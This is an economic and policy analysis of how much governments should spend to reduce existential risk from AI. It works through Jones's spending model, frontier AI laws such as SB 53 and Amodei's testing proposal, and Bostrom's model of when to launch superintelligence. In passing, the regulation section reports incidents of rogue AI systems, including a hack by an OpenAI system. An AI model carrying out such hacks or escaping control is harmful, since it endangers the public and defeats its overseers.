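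Jones acknowledges that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, and that the pandemic was short. About 1.3 million Americans also died despite the lost output, and the comparison doesn't show how many more would have died without it.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home during Covid protected themselves first, and that a government buying vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, whereas a country that pays for AI safety research protects everyone else equally. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* points out that the deaths and the costs were much clearer for Covid than they are for AI. It suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on climate change, far less than Jones's baseline.

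The pandemic is therefore good evidence that people will accept a large loss of income to avoid a frightening risk of death, but it does little to support any particular budget for reducing AI risk.

### Why the price of a life cannot stay fixed

A fixed price per life works only for small risks. At $10 million per life, avoiding even a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones therefore starts from how much people enjoy consumption and derives the price of safety from that.

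The key parameter is the risk aversion coefficient, θ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones sets it to 2. Someone who has given up half of their income then values another dollar four times as much as before, so people become less willing to spend each additional dollar on safety. Solving Jones's equation for larger risks gives spending of about 33% of GDP at a 5% risk, 40% at 10% and 55% at 50%. With a fixed price per life, spending at a 50% risk would be 77% of GDP.

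Lashkari cites research on how the value of a statistical life rises with income, which implies a θ of only 0.3 to 0.8. People would then mind the sacrifice less, and at θ = 0.5 the baseline share rises from 15.8% to about 19%. But θ doesn't affect whether to start spending, because people who have spent nothing still have their full income.

### The risk at which spending stops

Spending should be zero if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. In Jones's model, this happens when

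k × m × p × V < 1

where V is the value of the life that remains after the decade. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will then have 30, so Jones reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, this is worth about 120 years of consumption. The break-even probability is therefore

p* = 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 120) ≈ 0.24%

Jones also gives a simpler approximation, which replaces 6.93 with 5 and puts the break-even at 0.33%. With either number, optimal spending at a 0.1% risk is zero, as Jones states. With 6.93, optimal spending then climbs steeply, to 1% of GDP at a risk of 0.26% and nearly 3% at 0.3%.

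The break-even depends on two assumptions about what money can do:

| A year's GDP removes | Money can remove 20% of the risk at most | 50% at most | 80% at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the removable risk | 1.8% | 0.73% | 0.46% |
| 50% of the removable risk | 0.59% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| 80% of the removable risk | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The highest figure is almost thirty times the lowest, though none of these assumptions is extreme. Two people who both put the risk at 0.5% could disagree about whether to spend anything, only because one is more hopeful about safety research.

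Jones deals with this uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values. The risk varies evenly between 0% and 2%, the share of it that spending can remove between 0% and 100%, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best amount is zero falls to 12.8%.

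In fewer than 2% of the runs in the first set, the recommended spending is above zero but below 1% of GDP. It is almost always either zero or very large, because the model doesn't include a small set of especially good projects to fund first.

These percentages also depend on the ranges Jones chose. He draws the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, which gives values below 0.1% only a 5% chance and excludes values like Evan Hubinger's 10% within a decade. So the 65.1% is not the probability that large spending is right. Someone who agrees with the sceptical forecasters of 2023 would get an optimal spending of zero in nearly every run.

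### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The model also has a units problem that changes the result by a factor of ten. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. But Jones calculates that people would pay only 0.6 years of GDP to eliminate all the removable risk, and this programme eliminates only two-thirds of it.

The same problem appears in dollars. GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the programme costs each American about $134,000 over the decade. It lowers each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $7.5 million per life, that reduction is worth about $25,000, less than a fifth of the cost.

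The error arises because the model measures spending in shares of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption. It therefore counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up. Jones's rough calculation, which avoids this mistake, takes the $100,000 that people would pay to avoid a 1% risk and spreads it over twenty years, giving about 5% of GDP a year. But that is the most people would pay to remove the entire risk, and the model assumes that spending can remove at most half of it.

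If the model charges for all ten years, the baseline break-even rises tenfold, to about 2.4%. Every other figure moves in the same way, so the amount that Jones gives for a 1% risk is the right amount for a 10% risk:

| Risk over the decade | Spending in Jones's version, % of GDP a year | Spending if all ten years count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
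| 5% | 33 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 40 | 15.8 |
| 50% | 55 | 33 |

A standard result about security spending supports the correction. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that under broad assumptions the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss it protects against. In Jones's baseline the removable loss is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so the limit is 0.22 years, or about 2.2% of GDP a year for a decade. Jones's 15.8% is seven times that. The limit applies however effective the spending is, and it is proportional to the risk, so at a 0.1% risk it would be about 0.2% of GDP, or roughly $70 billion a year.

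Jones's later work does not change the conclusion. Jones presented the same simulation results in August 2025 and again concludes in the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. A rough calculation that counts all ten years suggests that no spending would be justified in more than four-fifths of the first set of runs.

The correction matters most for people with middling estimates. With or without it, the sceptics of 2023 should spend nothing, and someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate should spend a great deal. The expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%, or about 0.8% per decade. If that catastrophe killed everyone, the risk would be above Jones's break-even level but still well below the corrected one.

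Giving weight to future people could reverse the answer again. Counting one future generation as large as the present one triples the value at stake and lowers the corrected break-even to about 0.8%.

### What the money could buy

Jones's analysis supports zero spending at a 1% risk because it assumes that money would do little to reduce the risk. If a year's GDP removes a quarter of the risk, the first $10 billion removes about 0.01% of it. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety work has to remove 0.15% of a 1% risk to justify its cost, so the first projects would have to be about thirteen times as effective as Jones assumes. They may well be, since the field has so little funding, but nobody has shown that they are.

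Gan (2026) observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe. Any figure for its effectiveness is therefore a judgement, and published judgements differ enormously. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a scenario in which one leading AI company moves some of its computing power from customers to safety research during an 18-month burst of rapid progress. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period, and the probability of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk is lower.

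That is at least 30% of the risk, and it would cost a tiny fraction of a year's American GDP. Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP removes 25% of the risk. Gan's figure is no better supported, since Gan sets the productivity of research to match another group's judgement about what a year's pause would achieve. But switching between the two assumptions would change the break-even far more than moving from a 1% risk to a 10% risk.

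Jones and Gan also disagree about how quickly returns diminish. In Jones's model, they diminish only because less removable risk is left, so the hundredth billion dollars does nearly as much good as the first. Gan assumes that doubling the share of its computing power that a company uses for safety, from 5% to 10%, speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If returns fall that steeply, governments should start spending at much lower risks than Jones's model implies, but should also stop adding money much sooner. A modest programme would then be justified across most of the disputed range, while the case for a programme costing several per cent of GDP would still depend on how high the risk is.

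It is also hard to see how safety research could absorb Jones's amounts. In an interview reported by Gilson (2026), Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Investment in AI infrastructure and models is on track to reach about $769 billion this year (Times of Oman, *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to $769bn in 2026*, 2026). Spending 1% of American GDP would equal 40% of that investment, and Jones's baseline of 15.8% would be more than six times that investment. No field could usefully hire researchers and buy equipment on that scale within a few years.

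Most of the money would therefore have to pay for something other than research. Jones suggests slowing AI development or concentrating on narrower systems, such as AI for medical research. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops. The main drawback of such proposals would be delayed or lost benefits from AI, which Jones's model does not include.

Actual spending is far lower than any of these amounts. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. That is about 0.0003% of American GDP, or about one three-thousandth of the 1% Jones recommends.

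More recent figures cover single companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how AI companies divide their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development computing in the week of 13–20 July. In 2024, a group of leading researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

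The 6% figure covers one company for one week and leaves out salaries, so it cannot be turned into a worldwide total. It suggests that the 2024 figure is now much too low, if companies' own safety work counts. Jones says in the interview that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". For someone who puts the risk at 1% or more, this is probably true of research, because the first few billion dollars only need to be reasonably effective, but that does not mean the right number is 1% of GDP.

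The existing funding may also be unreliable. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that several of the largest private funders hold much of their wealth in AI companies. If so, a crash in the value of those companies would also cut safety budgets. Chen's commenters thought this might not matter much, because AI would probably advance more slowly after a crash.

### Who would pay

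The case is weaker for smaller countries, as it was for the $400 billion package. A country with American incomes but a tenth of the population would buy a tenth as much research with the same share of its GDP, while each citizen would have as much to lose as an American. If it acted alone, its break-even would be ten times as high, or about 24% counting all ten years of spending, so it has good reason to let others pay.

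Chevalier uses spending on asteroid defence as evidence of what governments actually pay to prevent extinction. The United States spent less than $2 billion on asteroid defence from 2015 to 2024. Chevalier generously assumes $3 billion, and guesses that the programme halved the chance of an impact that would devastate the country. That would cut the risk over ten years by about 0.0012 percentage points, saving about 4,000 American lives in expectation. The implied value of a life is around $750,000, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

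If Americans really valued protection from extinction so little, the break-even for AI spending would be ten times higher again. But the low budget may not reflect what they want. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. People may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough against a very small risk. That would be even harder for AI risk, because its probability is a matter of opinion, whereas astronomers can track asteroids.

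Chevalier also suggests that the public may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, whereas Jones assumes the two are equally bad. The break-even would then be higher than in Jones's model. Longtermists would object that extinction is worse than that sum, but their reason depends on people who are not yet alive.

A reader of the forum post objected that charities can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, while Jones is prepared to pay $10 million per life, 2,000 times as much. The post's author replied that Jones is addressing governments, whose cost-benefit rules count their own citizens. This answers the objection for an American agency, which cannot save American lives for $5,000 each, but not for a donor who cares equally about people everywhere. For that donor, AI safety spending has to save lives for less than the charities do. If future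 generations do not count, only the most effective research is likely to meet that standard.

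## Testing, reporting and transparency rules for AI developers

Rules about what AI developers must publish, report and test cost far less than the budgets in Jones's model. The cheapest of these rules are justified at nearly any level of risk, though people often say this of all of them. It is less true of rules that delay or block an AI model, and it is false of rules that make people feel safer than they are.

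### What the laws require

California's main law on advanced AI is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York, through its RAISE Act, and Illinois have also enacted rules on safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act sets its own obligations for the most capable models.

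| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, report before each release, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of such models | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
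| AI Act (EU) | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and of others that the European Commission designates | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |

The Californian thresholds are in the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, and the European one is in Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

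SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. A large developer's framework must explain how the company identifies and limits such risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that companies may leave out trade secrets and details that would harm security. Every developer above the computing threshold, whether or not it counts as large, must also publish a report before it releases a new or substantially changed model. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the report must cover the model's capabilities, its limitations and any use of outside evaluators, among other things.

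SB 53 doesn't require outside testing. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds no mandate for independent audits, no power to stop a release and no dedicated regulator. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and a shutdown mechanism and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought it would restrict every use of the most advanced models, according to Lawfare.

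After several incidents involving rogue AI systems, Newsom ordered California agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the tougher bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight.

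Congress has passed no comparable law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state rules. That could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to respond coolly.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for mandatory testing in June 2026. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements:

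- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
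- The law would pace AI development more generally, for instance by holding back models that reach certain capabilities before safety has caught up.

The government could also block a release, or even a company's internal training or use of a model, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the further conditions that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws and that compliant companies should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

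Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed, because developers' choices change it. That is a good reason to regulate, but the value of a rule still depends on how large the risk would be without it.

The five elements vary widely in cost. The first three mostly require companies to do paperwork, pay staff and provide access, while the last two can stop a company from doing something profitable.

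### How little a cheap rule has to achieve

There seems to be no official or scholarly estimate of what the American rules cost developers. If a US rule cost $1 billion a year, for example, that money would pay for 2,000 people at $500,000 each, which is probably far more than a handful of companies need to write frameworks and report incidents.

At $10 million per life, the rule has to save 100 American lives a year in expectation. Among 340 million people, it therefore breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million. The share of the risk it must remove depends on how large the risk is:

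| Yearly risk of extinction from AI | Rule costs $100 million a year | $1 billion | $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 2.9% | 29% | Cannot break even |
| 0.001% | 0.29% | 2.9% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.29% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.29% |
| 1% | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% over a decade, or about 0.01% a year, the $1 billion rule would have to remove about 0.3% of that risk to be worth its cost. If the risk is 50% over a decade, the rule would have to remove less than 0.0005% of it. The sceptical forecasters of 2023 put the risk at 0.12% by 2100, or about 0.0016% a year. Even they should support the rule if it removes 2% of the risk, or 0.2% if it costs $100 million instead.

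These thresholds are low, but a reporting rule may not meet all of them. The rule makes a model safer only if a report or a whistleblower leads someone to act who would not have acted otherwise. Its benefits also exclude precautions that companies would have taken anyway, which are hard to separate out because customers want AI systems that do as they are told. A company that already publishes a thorough safety framework might change very little when the law requires one.

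For most of the disputed range, then, the uncertainty about whether disclosure changes anyone's behaviour matters more than the uncertainty about p(doom).

### Rules that are worth having even if the risk is negligible

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should stop relying on these estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory, or judgement. Nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened, and there is no theory of it comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts. That leaves judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ by orders of magnitude.

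A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster estimates rare risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet under a standard scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

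They conclude that governments should choose policies compatible with a range of risk estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They would rule out restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They also object to such restrictions because they hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

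A policy has a break-even probability of zero if its everyday benefits, such as less fraud or fewer cyberattacks and accidents, cover its whole cost. If a rule that costs $1 billion a year prevents $600 million of ordinary harm a year, the reduction in extinction risk has to justify only the remaining $400 million, and the break-even probability falls by 60%. If the rule prevents $1 billion of ordinary harm a year, it is worth having even for someone who is certain that AI will never cause human extinction.

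How plausible that is depends on the rule's cost. The expert panel's 62% chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050, again priced at $100 billion, amounts to an expected loss of about $2.6 billion a year. To cover its cost, a $1 billion rule would have to prevent nearly 40% of that loss, which seems unlikely, while a $100 million rule would have to prevent only about 4%.

The rule also has to apply to ordinary harms, and SB 53 mostly doesn't. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover a hack by an OpenAI system and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, called this omission a mistake. The law's narrow scope keeps its costs low, which the Reason Foundation likes, but gives up many of the benefits that would make it worthwhile even if catastrophic risk were zero. A wider reporting duty that included smaller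 hacks and accidents would cost more but might be easier to justify to a sceptic. It would also give governments evidence about how AI systems fail, which Narayanan and Kapoor should welcome, since they want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence.

### What if the risk is high?

A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader was happy to look for policies that help when the risk is negligible, but thought governments should also check that those policies help when it is high.

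Reporting rules pass this second check only in the sense that they are better than nothing. If the risk is 50% over a decade and a rule removes 0.5% of it, the risk falls to 49.75%. The rule is worth far more than it costs, but it is nowhere near enough. A government that considered only policies with a break-even of zero would never consider the stronger measures this level of risk would call for. It would in effect be acting on the lowest risk estimate, even though it claimed not to rely on any estimate.

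Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to justify the risk estimate behind the restriction. They place the burden of proof only on that side, so they set aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. This is reasonable for a ban on, say, publishing a small model that anyone can download, but less convincing for systems that might kill people who never agreed to the danger, because those people's freedom counts too.

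The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the threat of extinction from AI, because the risk is not zero and the harm would be irreversible. Their argument does not depend on the exact probability of extinction. It supports taking some action, but it does not establish whether a published safety framework is enough or whether a state must stop a company from training a model.

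### Costs that compliance figures leave out

Even a good estimate of compliance costs would cover only what companies spend to follow the rules. It would leave out the harm that concerns David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big labs can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot.

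The arithmetic supports his argument where compliance costs are fixed. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.2% for one earning $10 billion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but is wary of Amodei's role because Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

But Anthropic's motives don't change a rule's effects, and the harm to competition depends mostly on the law's threshold. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, so a start-up escapes most of them. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill by Anthropic that counts any model above 10²⁵ operations as frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought it would eventually cover far smaller start-ups. The criticism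 is fair, because computing gets cheaper and more companies cross a fixed threshold each year. A revenue threshold would largely solve this problem, but a law that exempts small developers does little about small models, which also worry safety advocates, particularly when anyone can download and modify them.

Slower releases could cost more than compliance. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a new model is worth $50 billion a year more to Americans than the one it replaces. If mandatory tests delay it by a month, Americans lose about $4 billion. With $1 billion of compliance costs, the total is about $5 billion, so to be worth it the rule has to cut the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 680,000 instead of 1 in 3.4 million. If the yearly risk is 0.01%, the rule must remove 1.5% of it, which is a large reduction to expect from a test that a dangerous model might pass. Publishing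 a framework doesn't delay releases, and embedded evaluators need not either if they work alongside a company's own staff.

False reassurance is the most worrying of these drawbacks because it can make a rule harmful. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects. An employee who wrongly believes the law covers them could speak up and lose their job. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside checks, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It cites the official California report on AI policy, which warned that tobacco companies distorted public understanding even though the evidence was available.

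Suppose a disclosure law removes 1% of the risk, but legislators then feel they have dealt with AI and drop a testing law that would have removed 3%. The disclosure law has left the country worse off, and the loss grows with the risk, so no risk estimate would justify passing it.

This could happen through federal law. LawAI describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill on frontier AI safety by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. A federal law that did little more than SB 53 and stopped states from going further might reduce safety overall, even if every duty in it were sensible. Amodei's condition that states may pass stricter laws therefore matters more than it might seem.

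### When the government can block a model

A power to block training or release is a different kind of policy from testing, reporting and transparency rules. It has little downside while nobody uses it, but each use deprives people of any benefits the model would have given them.

Suppose blocking a model for a year costs Americans $100 billion in lost benefits. If this removed all of that year's risk from AI, it would be worthwhile if the yearly risk were above 0.003%, the same break-even as for a $1 billion reporting rule that removes 1% of the risk. But other developers may have models that are nearly as capable, so blocking one model is unlikely to remove nearly all of the risk. If it removes 2%, the break-even rises to about 0.15% a year.

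That threshold is well inside the disputed range. The expert panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is about 0.07% a year, so someone who accepts it should let the model go ahead, even assuming the panel's catastrophe would kill everyone. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, which is high enough that someone who accepts it should block the model.

In practice, an agency would have to judge a particular model, and testing could inform that judgement better than a general p(doom) could. The agency would still have to decide how much risk is "unacceptable". Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He supports the power anyway, because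 the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own plans. Both points are persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also stronger here than against reporting rules, because the government would be stopping a company based on an estimate that others can reasonably reject.

Liability avoids some of this difficulty because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has to make its own estimate of the risk. The more dangerous its model, the more it would expect to pay. But this works only for harm that the company can afford to pay for and that leaves survivors who can sue.

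The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days does not require judging how dangerous a particular model is. It would apply to every model that is much more capable than the last, including harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if the reduction in risk outweighs the downsides of delay.

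## Delaying superintelligence by months or years

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI would prevent some of these deaths, more people will die if it is delayed, whether by the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal or by several years. Even a government that cares only about people alive today therefore has a reason to hurry as well as a reason to be careful.

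The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out this argument in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. Waiting might make the operation safer, but the patient might die in the meantime. Bostrom counts only existing people and measures everything in years of life, so he doesn't have to put a monetary value on a life.

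### Launch now or never

In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years.

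Let p be the launch risk, the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever p is below about 97%. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The same formula shows how much extra life would justify a given risk. At a launch risk of 50%, success has to add 40 years to the average life. At 10% it has to add about four and a half years, at 1% five months, and at 0.1% two weeks. If superintelligence would at least double people's remaining years, launching is at least as good as never launching at any risk from 0.1% to 50%. The exact risk hardly matters in that case, but people who say it hardly matters are usually arguing against launching.

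The 97% threshold assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. If safety never improves, Bostrom's advice is then to launch immediately at a risk of 20% and never to launch at 50%. Under the formula, the advice changes at a risk of about 44%. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% is above that threshold, unlike most forecasters' estimates.

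Bostrom also recognises that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore runs versions in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. These versions support somewhat more caution but do not change the general pattern.

Launch risk also differs from most published estimates because it assumes that someone launches superintelligence. The expert panel's 5% by 2100 includes futures in which nobody does. If the panel thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by then, and that no weaker AI could cause such a catastrophe, its estimate of launch risk would be 10%.

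### How long to wait

The more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, after more safety research. Bostrom's timing model needs four numbers: the yearly death rate before launch (d₀, one in 40, or 2.5%), the death rate after a successful launch (d₁, one in 1,400), the launch risk today (p), and the speed at which safety research lowers that risk (s). If people launch after t years, the average person can expect to live this many more years:

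(1 − e^(−d₀t)) ÷ d₀ + e^(−d₀t) × (1 − p × e^(−st)) ÷ d₁

The first part is the life people can expect during the wait. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest when

t = (1 ÷ s) × ln[p × (d₀ + s) ÷ (d₀ − d₁)]

or at t = 0 if this gives a negative number. Some of the results, without discounting, are:

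| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Risk today 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | No wait | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | No wait | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 7 weeks | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year |

The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45% after one year.

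The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. Suppose the launch risk is 50%. If a year of research removes a tenth of that risk, the chance of a successful launch rises from 50% to 55%, while 2.5% of people die waiting. The average person's chance of reaching a long life after launch rises from 50% to about 54%, so it is better to wait the year. If the research removes only a hundredth of the risk, that chance falls to about 49%, and it is better to launch immediately. If the research removes nearly all of the risk within a year, delaying much longer gains little.

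If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone falls by 10% a year, the best policy is to wait until it reaches about 19% and then launch, whether it starts at 20% or 50%. A higher estimate today therefore lengthens the wait but does not make the eventual launch safer. Many people who support a delay would strongly object to launching at that level of risk.

### The model has too many people dying during the wait

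The timing model overstates the harm of short delays. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among the eight billion people alive. The actual rate is 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.78% of the population. Bostrom's average of 40 years of remaining life is reasonable, but most of the people it describes will die towards the end of that period, whereas a constant death rate moves many of their deaths into the next few years.

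Putting today's actual death rate into the formula gives much lower break-even probabilities for waiting at all:

| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Waiting is worthwhile above, in Bostrom's model | With today's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but correcting the death rate changes the best launch time for some common risk estimates. Under the original model, someone who puts the launch risk at 10% and expects it to fall by a tenth each year should launch immediately. With the actual death rate, they should wait about four years. At a 50% risk, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to well over a decade.

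All these thresholds are averages, and people differ widely in how likely they are to survive a delay. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years. If the launch risk falls from 10% to 3.5% in that time, waiting is clearly in their interest. A person with a year to live would probably die during such a wait, and might reasonably prefer a launch tomorrow even at a 50% risk. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the healthy and comfortable, and that a government which gives extra weight to the worst-off should launch sooner.

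Better medicine would also strengthen the case for a longer delay. If new treatments cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people alive today would live to see the launch.

### Pausing just before launch

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest after a superintelligent system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk from launching the system falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause is zero if the initial risk is 1%, under four months if it is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

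These pauses end exactly when one of the assumed phases does. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 50% get the same advice here because Bostrom assumes research slows sharply after 1.3 years. If progress slowed more gradually, their best pauses would differ. Research would quite plausibly go faster with the real system available, but nobody knows how much faster or for how long.

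Bostrom sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If superintelligence is ten years away by default and the risk is 50%, the best strategy in one version of his model is to build it as fast as possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 8.7 years early. A commenter compared this to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last moment. The comparison is a bit unfair, since Bostrom also models safety tests that shorten the pause when a system passes and extend it when it fails. But the strategy requires whoever controls the system to stop when the tests go badly, and Bostrom says the value of testing depends on this.

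Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret military programmes, or become permanent without anyone deciding it should. Computing power would keep improving in the meantime, so AI might advance more abruptly once the pause ended. He therefore says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

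### What a 75-day wait has to achieve

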